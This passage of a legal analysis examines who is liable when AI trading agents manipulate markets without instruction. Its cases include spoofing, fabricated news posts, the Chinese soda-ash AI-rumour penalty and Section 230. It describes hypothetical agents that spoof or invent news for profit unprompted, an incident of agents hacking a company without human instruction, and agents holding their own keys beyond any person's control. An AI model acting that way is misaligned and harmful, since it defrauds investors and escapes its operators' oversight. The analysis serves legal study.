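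Pooled knowledge has also supported a criminal conviction. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit upheld a finding that a bank had willfully failed to report a large withdrawal, though it was reportable only as the sum of several smaller ones. But all these theories require that a person knew something. In the unprompted case, nobody at the firm knew any part of the scheme, so there is no knowledge to combine.

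### Why vicarious liability stalls

If a firm hires a trader, trains her properly and tells her to make money, but she spoofs on her own initiative, the firm can still be vicariously liable because she acted within her job and partly for its benefit. The firm may not be vicariously liable if software, rather than an employee, places the same orders for the same profit.

Vicarious liability faces two obstacles. It requires a legal agent, and the law of agency does not treat software as one. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in unexpected ways. Fraud also requires a state of mind that the law can attribute to the employer, and courts do not recognize one in software. The sentence "announce a hospital order to raise the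 price" would nearly prove intent in an employee's email, but in the agent's log it is evidence of what the software was doing and of what the operator could have read.

The law attributes acts to an operator much more easily than it attributes mental states. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, cite a Connecticut statute under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew about it. The operator of the trading agent could not seriously argue that somebody else made the share purchases. But attributing the orders to the operator does not establish that the operator intended to cancel them.

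In criminal cases, due process also generally prevents courts from imprisoning people for acts they did not commit, direct, aid or know about, as Peterson and Nolette (2025) point out in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*. This protects the individual operator. Companies have less protection because courts routinely convict them vicariously, but Peterson and Nolette quote a federal appeals court's statement that corporate criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees."

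### Judging software by objective standards

Ayres and Balkin think the law should stop looking for a state of mind in programs that have none, and they propose two substitutes. Courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or, where a statute requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, courts could ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program behaved reasonably.

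Ayres and Balkin reason that subjective tests mainly protect human liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required proof that a man prosecuted for online threats had some understanding of how threatening his messages were, partly because a stricter rule would frighten people out of lawful speech, which cannot happen to software. Ayres and Balkin add that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not reduce anyone's duty of care.

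The example of the human trader supports that last argument, because a firm that replaces her with software does reduce its exposure. The argument is weaker for someone who trades alone. A person who carelessly misleads the market by hand has not committed fraud, but under Ayres and Balkin's reasonableness test, the same carelessness with software could satisfy a rule that normally requires intent. The threat of liability can also deter the people who operate software, even if it has no effect on the software itself. Erickson defends the scienter requirement partly because punishing every statement that proves wrong would discourage companies from publishing useful information. A company that used software to draft its announcements could be discouraged in the same way.

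Presuming that people intend the foreseeable consequences of their programs would work particularly badly for spoofing. Honest market makers can foresee that their programs will cancel most of their orders, so the presumption would treat most of them as spoofers. A court would need a narrower presumption, perhaps one that applied only to orders the program systematically withdraws as soon as they are likely to trade.

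Ayres and Balkin's reasonableness test is more promising for posts. In discussing defamation, they argue that people who publish a language model's output should take reasonable steps to verify it, at least until invented facts become rare. An operator who lets an agent make factual claims about a company whose shares it holds, with no check on where the claims came from, would fail that test. For sellers, the negligence standard in section 17(a)(2) already comes close to this. Extending the test to section 10(b) would be much harder, because the Supreme Court based the scienter requirement on the statute's wording.

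In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose a way to hold the operator liable that changes the intent standard less. They argue that legal intent is functional, meaning that courts infer it from behavior and impute it from one party to another whenever a doctrine requires it. On their view, a court can use a list of factors to decide whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, and can attribute it to a person or company without making the system a legal person.

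Legal personality is unnecessary, but it is unclear where the imputed intent would come from. When a court attributes an employee's intent to a railroad, a human being had that intent first. When a jury infers intent from a fill rate, it treats the fill rate as evidence about a mind it already assumes exists. A judge who found intent in the agent's behavior alone would be taking a new step, which is easier to imagine in a case about civil penalties than in one about prison.

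### Opaque models and practitioners' doubts

Bathaee's doubts go further. In his example, an AI trading program told to maximize profit might do so through market manipulation, and this might be unclear to its creators beforehand and to courts afterwards. Intent tests would then fail because the program's conduct may reveal nothing about its user's intent, and nobody may be able to reconstruct why it made its decisions. Since many claims must allege intent from the start, victims might never get into court.

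Bathaee distinguished strong black boxes, which nobody can analyze even by studying their outputs, from weak ones, where testing gives a rough ranking of the factors that influence a decision. Many trading agents should be weak black boxes. An investigator with a copy of the agent could run it in a simulator, once with traders who can see its bids and once with traders who cannot. If the large bids make money only when others see them, the investigator has learned what the bids accomplish without needing to understand how the model works internally. Language-model agents also write out reasoning, which the systems Bathaee described in 2018 did not do, though the written reasons may not be what produced the trade.

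Even if the agent in the unprompted case were perfectly transparent, and an expert could show the jury exactly why it posted about the hospital, the jury would still know nothing about what the operator intended. Opacity is therefore not the main problem, and Bathaee's point about conduct that reveals nothing of the user's mind would hold however much tools for explaining models improved.

Joseph Hall, a partner at Davis Polk, similarly wrote that manipulation law assumes "an actor whose intent is to mislead the market" and that agentic AI directly threatens that assumption, in a passage quoted in the firm's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026). In September, Hall asked in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* whether anything can substitute for scienter when no person is behind a financial crime. He was responding to an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another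 company without human instruction. His doubt is justified for the unprompted case under section 10(b), but it is too broad as a description of all manipulation law, given section 17(a)(2) and (3) and the EU's rule on orders.

Peterson and Nolette test the criminal law with a hypothetical. A small securities trading firm programs its agent to obey the law, but the agent's training material includes a version of the US Code from before Congress banned spoofing in 2010. The agent concludes that spoofing is legal and spoofs widely. They think that no person at the firm acted knowingly or willfully, that negligence is the worst anyone could prove, and that prosecutors may leave such cases to civil enforcement.

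Their conclusion seems right, though the old statute book does little to support it. A human trader who knowingly placed bids in order to cancel them could not escape liability because he had read an outdated law. The firm is protected because no human knew about the bids. The spoofing ban would also apply only if the firm were trading futures, not just securities.

The question of whose intent counts is older than language models. In *Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price of Futures Contracts?*, Scopino (2016) observed that many of the CFTC's claims require a culpable mental state, and that self-adjusting programs were already trading. One was Dagger, a Citigroup system that the bank's head of algorithmic products called "self-learning". Scopino, a CFTC lawyer writing in a personal capacity, also examined the duty to supervise, which does not depend on who meant to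 manipulate.

### Quoine and the programmer's knowledge

One of the few appellate judgments on the state of mind behind automated trades comes from contract law. On April 19, 2017, a fault on a Singapore cryptocurrency platform run by Quoine left its order book almost empty. A program belonging to the trading firm B2C2 was offering ether at about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market price. The platform's software bought at that price on behalf of customers. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the customers had traded by mistake and that B2C2 must have known it.

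In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal examined the knowledge of the programmer, Maxime Boonen, because no human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. It reasoned that a deterministic program does only what its programmer has told it to do. The test was whether Boonen wrote the program with actual or constructive knowledge that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and whether he was acting to take advantage of such a mistake. The court found that he was not, and B2C2 won.

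This method gives sensible results for a rule-based spoofing program, because an investigator can ask why the programmer wrote a condition that cancels the large bids when the small offer fills. With a learned policy, the programmer can truthfully answer that nobody wrote that condition and that the code only rewards profit. The investigator then finds no relevant knowledge, even if the agent behaves exactly as the rule-based program does.

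The court's reasoning depends on somebody having chosen the output, so randomness does not explain the difference. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* defines a deterministic algorithm as one that produces the same output from the same input by applying rules set in advance, but a program can have one of these properties without the other. A trained network whose settings no longer change can give the same response to the same input every time, though no person wrote its rules. A handwritten spoofing program that picks its order sizes at random is unpredictable in detail, but its design is entirely deliberate.

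It is also unclear who would count as the programmer of a language-model agent. Hundreds of people may have worked on the model without hearing of the device maker, while the operator wrote two sentences of instructions and no code.

Two parts of the judgment are still useful. The court expected Boonen to foresee only the type of mistake, not the particular fault. A court could treat an operator the same way if they knew that agents invent news but not what this one would invent. The court also extended the relevant period to run from the programming until the contract, so someone who learns of the problem later and lets the program run in order to profit is in no better position than someone who planned it. Letting it run is the tolerated case, and the reasoning applies regardless of how the software came to behave as it did.

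### The FTC's position

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has less trouble with agents because it does not have to prove that a company intended to deceive consumers. Its principal statute, Section 5 of the FTC Act, forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, whether or not they are intentional. At a Reuters event on September 25, 2026, the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, dismissed talk of agents as independent actors. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC* (2026), reads the remarks as the administration's clearest statement yet that companies answer for their agents.

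Ferguson's comparison fits cases in which someone told the tool what to do. The statute also covers cases in which no one did. If a shop's agent invents a discount, the FTC can act on the false claim whether or not a human asked for it. Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story", and Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need logs showing who authorized a task and what limits applied. In a section 10(b) case, the same logs would instead be evidence of what the operator knew.

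The FTC has generally left securities markets to the SEC, so its position offers a comparison rather than another way to charge the trading agent's operator. Zweifel-Keegan contrasts that position with hacking law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer, and Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told a Senate subcommittee that this wording is poorly suited to autonomous agents. Section 10(b) and the spoofing ban have the same problem.

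## Who is the speaker when software writes the post

The FTC can act on a false claim without proving that anyone at the company meant it. Rule 10b-5(b) requires more. It forbids a person to "make" an untrue statement, so anyone who sues under it over a false post must show who made the statement and what that person knew. Spoofing cases rarely raise the question of who acted, since every order comes from somebody's trading account. But a post can come from an account that nobody at the operator reads, or one the operator does not know exists.

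### The maker of a statement

*Janus Capital Group, Inc. v. First Derivative Traders* (2011) is the leading U.S. Supreme Court decision. Janus Capital Management ran mutual funds for Janus Investment Fund, a legally separate trust owned by the funds' investors. The trust's prospectuses suggested that the management firm would curb market timing, in which fast traders profit from out-of-date fund prices at other investors' expense. In September 2003, New York's attorney general alleged that the firm and its parent, Janus Capital Group, had secretly allowed market timing. Investors withdrew their money, and the parent's shares fell from $17.68 to $13.50 within the month. The parent's shareholders sued, arguing that the management firm had helped write the prospectuses.

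The Court held by five votes to four that only the trust had made the statements. The maker of a statement is whoever has "ultimate authority" over its wording and whether to publish it. Justice Thomas compared the management firm to a speechwriter, who drafts the words while the speaker takes the credit or blame. He added that when a statement names its source, the name is usually strong evidence of who made it.

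In dissent, Justice Breyer objected that several people can make a statement together, and that employees constantly make statements that a superior could have changed. He also worried about guilty managers who trick an innocent board into publishing a lie. The managers would not be the makers and the board would lack scienter, so perhaps nobody would be liable. The majority left open whether section 20(b) of the Exchange Act covers people who act through innocent intermediaries. An agent's false post can leave a similar gap, because the operator has authority over the post but nobody has scienter. Section 20(b) fits this case awkwardly because it concerns acts done through "any other person", and software is not obviously a person.

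*Janus* matters much less outside Rule 10b-5(b). Section 17(a)(2) does not contain the word "make", and the Eleventh Circuit held in *SEC v. Big Apple Consulting USA* (2015) that *Janus* does not apply to it. The wire fraud statute does not require a maker either, and the EU and Chinese rules cover people who merely spread false information. The SEC, unlike private investors, can also sue people who help the maker.

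### Spreading someone else's falsehood

In October 2009 Francis Lorenzo, who worked at a small brokerage, emailed two prospective investors that a waste-to-energy company had $10 million in "confirmed assets". The company had recently disclosed total assets of less than $400,000. Lorenzo's supervisor had asked him to send the emails, supplied the central content and approved them. The D.C. Circuit therefore treated the supervisor as the maker of the statements, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Lorenzo v. SEC*.

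In *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless held Lorenzo liable by six votes to two. Breyer wrote the opinion this time and Thomas dissented. NYU's *Lorenzo v. SEC* explains that people who spread false statements with intent to defraud can violate clauses (a) and (c) of Rule 10b-5, and section 17(a)(1), even if they did not make the statements.

Lorenzo's intent was not in dispute by then. In *The U.S. Supreme Court Expands the Scope of Securities Fraud Liability*, the law firm McCarthy Tétrault expected more difficulty with people only tangentially involved in spreading a lie. The Court's example was a mailroom clerk. An employee who pastes an agent's drafts into a company account each morning without reading them looks much like that clerk. An employee who knows that the hospital order is invented and posts it anyway is in Lorenzo's position, even if the agent wrote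 every word and a manager approved it.

### Three ways to connect an agent to an account

No court appears to have applied either decision to an automated agent's posts, but some answers are fairly clear. One example is the case of the agent that owns shares in the medical device maker and drafts the false news of the hospital order.

If the operator approves each post, the operator is the maker of the statement and the agent's role is like a speechwriter's, even if the approval took half a second or covered 50 drafts at once. Haste affects only what the operator knew. An operator who clicked "approve all" may honestly have missed the invented order, and would then have made a false statement without scienter, unless it was reckless to approve unread claims about a company whose shares they held.

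Many operators will instead give the agent standing access to an account and let it determine when to post. A court would probably call such an operator the maker of the posts, because the *Janus* test concerns authority over the content, which a person can have without using it. The operator can require approval, forbid certain subjects, delete posts and disconnect the agent, and the posts appear under the operator's name. The operator could argue that nobody controls the content of a post they have never seen, but that argument has some appeal only on the question of fault. If the court found that the operator was the maker, the case would then depend on scienter.

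An operator might cite *Janus* to argue that it merely hosted what the software wrote. The Court said there that hosting a document on a website does not mean adopting it as one's own statement, but the documents were another company's prospectuses. Readers of an operator's account have no other speaker to attribute the post to. If the operator reads the false post and shares it again, *Lorenzo* also applies.

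An agent with a browser and an email address might open its own account under a name that doesn't identify the operator, such as "MedDevice Watch". An operator that doesn't know about the account can stop the agent but has never had a chance to delete the post, so it has a much stronger argument that it lacks ultimate authority over the post. A court could still decide that authority over the agent includes authority over everything the agent publishes. Otherwise, the post might have no maker, which would defeat a claim under clause (b) before the court considered intent.

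*Janus* is a weaker defense for an operator who knows about the account and keeps quiet. The Court noted that nobody had accused the management firm of filing the prospectuses itself and falsely attributing them to the trust. Using an account that looks independent to praise one's own shares is close to such false attribution. It may also be a deceptive scheme under clauses (a) and (c), regardless of who counts as the maker.

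### The soda ash case in Sichuan

The closest decided case comes from China, where a regulator does not have to identify the maker of a statement. On August 3, 2026, the CSRC's Sichuan office disclosed a penalty against an investor named Sun, who had traded futures on soda ash, a chemical used to make glass. The China Securities Journal (中国证券报) report *用AI编造“小作文”，监管出手重罚* (2026) describes the decision in detail.

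On November 28, 2023, an account that Sun controlled on Baidu's publishing platform posted four similar articles in about two hours. They claimed that a boiler failure had stopped soda ash production at a company in Inner Mongolia and that repairs would take at least six months. On the evening of November 30, the account posted 13 more articles in 42 minutes, claiming that an earthquake had damaged the company's factory. All 17 articles were false. Sun had used an AI tool to generate them from online rumors about the company.

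By the following day, the boiler articles had only 2,061 reads, 1,749 of them for a single article, and the earthquake articles had only 6,733. Investors used the Shenzhen exchange's question-and-answer site to ask the company about the claims, and others complained to a regulatory hotline. The regulator relied on reactions like these, rather than a measured price move, to conclude that the articles had disrupted the futures market.

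Sun made 85,028.85 yuan (roughly $12,000) after fees from trading soda ash futures during this period, according to 中国互联网联合辟谣平台's *用AI编造期货市场“小作文”，监管出手重罚* (2026), a notice on China's official rumor-refuting platform. The regulator confiscated the profit and fined Sun 400,000 yuan. It applied Article 16 of the Futures and Derivatives Law, which forbids fabricating or spreading false or misleading information that disrupts the market.

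Sun contested the penalty on several grounds:

| Sun's argument | The regulator's answer |
|---|---|
| The conduct was trivial and did no harm | It disrupted the normal flow of information in the futures market |
| He was not at fault | He fabricated and published several articles without verifying them, so his intent was obvious |
| His profit did not come from the false articles | Profit from futures trades made during the violation counts as unlawful gain |
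| He had a long-term mental illness and had cooperated | The fine already reflected his cooperation, and he had not shown that he lacked control of his actions |
| The investigation took too long | The authorities discovered the violation within two years and met the time limits |

Sun denied fault in these arguments but did not blame the software. An investor named Ban did blame it, in a case that Beijing's regulator disclosed in May 2026. Ban had found a false article about chip orders at a listed company, rewritten it with more exaggeration and published it on WeChat in August 2025. He argued that AI had generated the content, that he meant no harm and that he had earned almost nothing, according to 金融界's *警惕AI金融“小作文”！“95后”投资者造谣套利遭重罚* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. The regulator rejected the arguments, confiscated his profit of 173.70 yuan and fined him 250,000 yuan.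 The person who wrote the original article had made 119.83 yuan and was fined 200,000 yuan.

Bai Yaohua, a lawyer quoted in the same report, said the AI defense fails because a regulator looks at the person's intent and the act of spreading the information, regardless of the technique used to produce the text. AI tools have no legal personality, so their users bear the consequences. An earlier case supports the point about technique because it involved the same kind of lie, although Sun's AI tool let him produce more articles. *重罚！用AI批量编造“小作文”获利八万五* (王, 2026), published in the newspaper National Business Daily, reports that in 2023 an investor took a real news story about the regulation of iron ore, changed the key words to soda ash, and was fined 200,000 yuan.

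A person directed the tool in the Sichuan case, so the decision does not settle how the law treats posts an agent makes without instruction. Sun used the tool to write about a particular company, published the results and traded the futures himself. Under American law, he would easily be the maker of every article.

The regulator's reasoning might still apply beyond the facts of Sun's case. The regulator inferred intent partly from Sun's publishing claims without verifying them, which American courts would be more likely to call recklessness or even negligence. An operator who lets an agent publish unchecked claims about a company does something similar. But Sun also fabricated the stories, so if an operator had fabricated nothing, a regulator would need to decide whether the failure to check was enough to show intent.

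American enforcers have also shown interest in people who use AI this way. *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures* (Prentice, 2026) reports that David Woodcock, the SEC's enforcement director, said on October 30, 2026 that AI and superintelligence had made scams much easier and cheaper to manufacture at scale. He wanted brokers and other firms to have processes to protect retail investors. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the agency's lawyers are looking for fraud that uses AI to dupe social media users. Those comments fit a case like Sun's but do not address an agent that invents news when its operator asked only for profit.

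### Who answers for a chatbot elsewhere

Courts outside securities law have more experience with false statements that no person chose to make. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow this. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found that this argument amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. It held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

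The ruling does not bind other courts, but its conclusion about who was speaking is persuasive. A company that puts software on its website is responsible for what the software tells customers, just as it is for the rest of the site. Carelessness was enough for liability in that case, but section 10(b) requires more, so the same conclusion would establish only that Air Canada was the speaker.

In September 2025 the regional court in Hamburg, Germany, reached a similar conclusion about public posts. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had falsely posted from its own X account that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. The court treated the statement as xAI's own and issued a preliminary injunction against the company. This case is the closest analogy to an agent with its own account, although xAI ran Grok's account openly, and an injunction against repeating a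 falsehood does not require proof of intent.

American defamation suits over AI output have mostly targeted developers, with little success so far. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia trial judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. She found that the journalist could not reasonably have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and his own knowledge of the lawsuit. She also found that Walters had suffered no damages and had not proved negligence, let alone the knowing or reckless falsehood that a public figure must show. The activist Robby Starbuck settled a suit against Meta that August, so it produced no ruling. As of late 2025, no American suit of this kind appears to have reached a jury.

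An operator whose agent posts about shares could not easily use OpenAI's defense. The journalist saw ChatGPT's warnings in the same conversation as the false claim. When an agent copies a claim into a public post, it leaves out the warning, so readers see an ordinary statement from somebody's account.

### Free speech and the publisher exclusion

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects much false speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals. But the Court has long treated fraud as unprotected. In *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), it allowed a fraud case against fundraisers who had allegedly misled donors about where their money went. It explained that honest speakers have enough room for mistakes because the state must prove that the speaker knew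 the statement was false and intended to mislead the listener.

Publishers get no exemption. In *SEC v. Pirate Investor* (2009), the Fourth Circuit upheld a fraud judgment against a newsletter publisher and its editor, who had sold a $1,000 report promising a quick profit on a uranium company. The editor falsely claimed that a company executive had told him the date the shares would rise. The publisher was liable even though it made its money by selling the report rather than the shares.

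Some publishers are excluded from a separate set of rules, those for investment advisers. Anyone in the business of giving investment advice for pay must normally register, but the Investment Advisers Act excludes the publisher of a "bona fide" financial publication "of general and regular circulation". Christopher Lowe kept publishing investment newsletters after the SEC revoked his firm's registration because of his criminal convictions. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the exclusion covered him, so it did not decide whether the First Amendment also protected him. His newsletters gave everyone the same advice, contained disinterested commentary rather than paid promotion, and were not timed to particular market events.

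Some automated commentary would meet those conditions. An agent that sends every subscriber the same daily note looks much like Lowe's newsletter if its operator has no position in the shares and takes no payment from the companies. If the agent also answers subscribers' questions about their own portfolios, the advice is no longer impersonal. The agent in the device maker example fails because it praises shares it is about to sell and posts when it needs a buyer. Many operators will never need the exclusion, since people who post for free are usually not in the advice business. The exclusion removes only the duties of an investment adviser, so Rule 10b-5 still applies.

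An agent's posts are less certain to count as speech when no person decided what to say. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a wrongful-death suit over a teenager's conversations with a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. An operator's better argument is probably that readers have a right to receive market commentary, whether a person or software writes it. That right would not protect a deliberate lie told for profit, but it could limit a new law that punished every false post about a company, regardless of how careful the operator had been or whether the operator held the shares. Section 17(a)(2) can be violated through negligence, but it is easier to defend than such a law because it applies only to people who obtain money or property in the offer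 or sale of securities.

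## Developers, platforms and agents with no known operator

When an operator lacks the guilty state of mind that the fraud rules require, or investigators can't identify the operator, they look at others who had a part in the conduct, such as the programmer who wrote the software, the company that built the model, and the social network that carried the posts. These parties are easier to find, but it is usually harder to prove what they knew.

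### The programmer who worked for Navinder Sarao

American prosecutors tried a software developer, Jitesh Thakkar, over a customer's spoofing but failed to convict him. Thakkar ran Edge Financial Technologies, a small Illinois firm. In October 2011 Navinder Sarao, a London trader who later pleaded guilty to spoofing, asked him for a custom program to trade S&P 500 futures.

One function, called Back-of-Book, kept Sarao's large orders from trading. On that exchange, increasing an order's size sends it to the back of the queue at its price. When another trader placed a big enough order behind Sarao's 300-contract order, the program cut his to 299 and then raised it back to 300, so that it was last in line. If part of his order still traded, the program cancelled the rest.

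The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2018) quotes Sarao as writing that constant one-contract changes "started to look a little strange", so he wanted the program to react only to larger orders. Thakkar noted in the contract he drew up in January 2012 that Sarao "doesn't want to be hit on the join orders", a type of order that used the function. From March 2012, Thakkar also sat on a CFTC advisory subcommittee, in a working group that discussed spoofing.

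In February 2018 a grand jury indicted Thakkar on one count of conspiracy to commit spoofing and two counts of spoofing (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States v. Jitesh Thakkar*). The judge acquitted him of conspiracy during the 2019 trial because there was no evidence of an agreement with Sarao. The jury deadlocked on the other two counts, with ten of the twelve jurors favoring acquittal, and the government chose not to retry him (Perkins Coie, *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case*, 2019).

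Those two counts accused Thakkar of aiding and abetting, so they depended on what he knew. The emails show that he knew what the function did, but jurors also had to decide whether he knew why Sarao wanted it. His lawyer compared him to someone who sells a phone that a customer later uses in a drug deal. The comparison is too simple, as Bloomberg Law suggested, because Thakkar built the function to Sarao's specifications. But Thakkar earned only about $24,000, while Sarao made more than $13 million from illegal trading.

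Prosecutors did not charge the programmer who wrote Michael Coscia's spoofing software. They said this was because he did not know Coscia intended any wrongdoing, according to Perkins Coie's *Bellwether Spoofing Case Goes to Trial in Chicago*. That explanation looks weak, because the programmer testified that Coscia wanted a decoy.

The CFTC settled its civil suit in 2020. The agency dropped its claims against Thakkar for good, and his firm agreed to pay $72,600, Rosen (2020) reported. Of that, $24,200 was the firm's fee for the software. The *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2020) also barred the firm from programming for futures traders for two years. It includes a finding that the firm knew Sarao planned to spoof, but the firm neither admitted nor denied this, and the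 finding was never tested at trial.

### What a helper must know

Under aiding and abetting law, a person who helps with a violation is liable as if they had committed it. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that criminal liability requires the helper to take an active step to further the crime and intend to bring it about, knowing in advance what it involves. Outside criminal law, the requirement depends on who is suing.

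| Who brings the case | What they must show about the helper |
|---|---|
| Department of Justice | Intent to further the crime, with advance knowledge of it |
| CFTC | Willful help, which in practice means knowledge of the violation and intent to further it |
| SEC | Substantial help, given knowingly or recklessly |
| Investors who lost money on futures | Willful help, as for the CFTC |
| Investors who lost money on securities | They cannot sue helpers under section 10(b) |

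The last row comes from *Central Bank of Denver v. First Interstate Bank of Denver* (1994), in which the Supreme Court found that section 10(b) does not mention people who help others violate it. Congress later restored the SEC's power to sue these helpers, but did not restore investors' power to do so.

Developers of general-purpose tools rarely know enough to be liable under any of these tests. A company that sells access to a language model knows that some of its millions of customers will commit fraud, but it doesn't know which ones. The Supreme Court considered a similar situation in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack sued social media companies that knew the group used their services. The Court held unanimously that the companies did not aid and abet the attack by offering the same service to everyone and failing to remove some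 bad users. The case concerned an anti-terrorism statute, but the Court based its reasoning on the common law of aiding and abetting.

A developer's legal risk increases as it learns more about a particular customer. AI companies commonly monitor how people use their models, so an employee might review a flagged conversation in which a customer asks for false stories about a company whose shares the customer holds. If the developer does nothing and the customer continues, the SEC could argue that the developer recklessly gave the customer substantial assistance. The argument would be stronger if the developer had adapted the agent for that customer, as Edge did for Sarao.

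Engineers inside the firm that commits the fraud face more legal risk. In April 2026, Nishad Singh, the former head of engineering at the failed crypto exchange FTX, settled the last part of a CFTC case against him for aiding and abetting fraud. Bennett, a lawyer at Baker Botts, thought the case set a precedent for pursuing executives who do not trade. But settlements do not bind courts, and Singh's knowledge of the fraud was not in dispute because he had already pleaded guilty to criminal charges.

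A more basic obstacle arises when an agent manipulates a market unprompted, because a helper is liable only for somebody else's violation. If the operator neither intended to deceive anyone nor was reckless, it has not violated section 10(b), and the developer has not helped anyone to violate it. The developer might still be liable for its own conduct, for instance if its engineers knew from testing that the agent would spoof and released it to profit from the spoofing. Prosecutors could then argue that the developer willfully caused the orders, but they would need far stronger evidence than proof that the developer should have tested more.

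### Selling manipulation as a service

Gotbit, a crypto market maker, had no such defense because it sold manipulation as a service. Between 2018 and 2024, it used software to trade clients' tokens back and forth between accounts it controlled. This wash trading made the tokens look popular, which could attract real buyers and help get the tokens listed on larger exchanges. Its founder, Aleksei Andriunin, described his code for creating such trades in a 2019 interview, and the firm kept spreadsheets comparing the volume it created with the market's real volume.

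Federal prosecutors in Boston announced charges against Gotbit and Andriunin in October 2024, and both pleaded guilty the following March. In June 2025 a judge sentenced Andriunin to eight months in prison and the firm to five years of probation. They also forfeited about $23 million in cryptocurrency.

Thakkar and Gotbit both supplied trading software. A jury had to infer what Thakkar understood from a few emails about order queues, while Gotbit told clients what it would do for them and ran the programs itself. Many future cases will probably fall between these two, such as an agent sold with a setting that "builds momentum" before a sale. The advertising would be important evidence in such a case, because a developer that promotes a feature for its effect on other traders can hardly claim it didn't know why customers wanted it.

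### Social platforms and Section 230

A platform that carries an agent's false post has a defense that developers of trading software lack. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. In *Universal Communication Systems v. Lycos* (2007), the First Circuit applied Section 230 to a financial message board where anonymous users had attacked a company and its shares, and held that the board's owner was not liable for the posts even though it knew about them.

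Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law, so prosecutors can still charge a platform that knowingly joins a pump-and-dump. Section 230 has no matching exception for civil suits by federal agencies. The Justice Department asked Congress to add one in 2020, but Congress did not. Even without Section 230, a platform that merely hosts a post would have a strong defense against the SEC, because it has not made the statement under *Janus* and seldom knows that a particular post is false.

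Section 230's protection is less clear if the platform's own model wrote the post. On X, for example, users can ask the chatbot Grok about a stock and it answers in public. Section 230 covers only information from "another" content provider, and defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. If Grok falsely says that a hospital has placed an order with a device maker, the company that runs Grok seems at least partly responsible for creating the claim.

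The company could reply that its model only rearranges what other people wrote, much as a search engine displays extracts from their pages. That argument is reasonably strong when the model copies a false sentence from a website, but weak when no source contains the claim. During oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that text an AI program generates goes beyond selecting other people's content and would not be protected by Section 230. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the lawmakers who wrote Section 230, have taken a similar view. But the Court decided *Gonzalez* without ruling on Section 230, and courts are not bound by a justice's remarks at argument or by lawmakers' later opinions about a statute.

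Losing the immunity would not make the platform liable for securities fraud. An investor would still have to prove scienter, and a platform whose chatbot made something up usually did not intend to deceive anyone. The immunity matters more for claims that require only negligence, such as some defamation suits by the company described in the false post.

### Agents that hold their own money

Developers can run an agent so that no person controls its accounts. In an experiment in October 2024, researchers from Nous Research, an AI company, and Flashbots, which studies crypto trading, gave a language-model agent an X account and an Ethereum wallet. They kept the account's password and the wallet's private key inside a sealed part of a computer's processor. For a time, even the researchers could not read them, so only the agent could post from the account or spend from the wallet.

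Such an agent would have trouble trading shares, since American brokers must identify their customers. It could trade tokens on decentralized exchanges, which are programs on a blockchain that accept orders from any wallet. Investigators who want to stop it or recover its profits have several places to look:

- The first payment into the wallet, which may come from an exchange that knows its customer's name.
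- The company that rents out the computer, or the one that supplies the language model, which can cut the agent off.
- The issuers of the main stablecoins, which can freeze those tokens in a particular wallet.
- The exchange where somebody eventually turns the tokens into dollars.

An agent that holds only ether and runs on its own hardware would avoid most of these. Courts may also be unable to seize the software as property. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit held that the government could not sanction blockchain programs that nobody can alter, because nobody can own them, so they are not property.

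Prosecutors can use civil forfeiture to sue property without a defendant, and a wallet's contents are clearly property. However, they have to show that the money came from a crime. If someone built the agent to defraud people and then disappeared, a judge could infer the intent from the agent's design. If nobody intended fraud, there may have been no crime, and the government may be unable to seize the money even though it knows where it is.

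### How far Ooki DAO stretches

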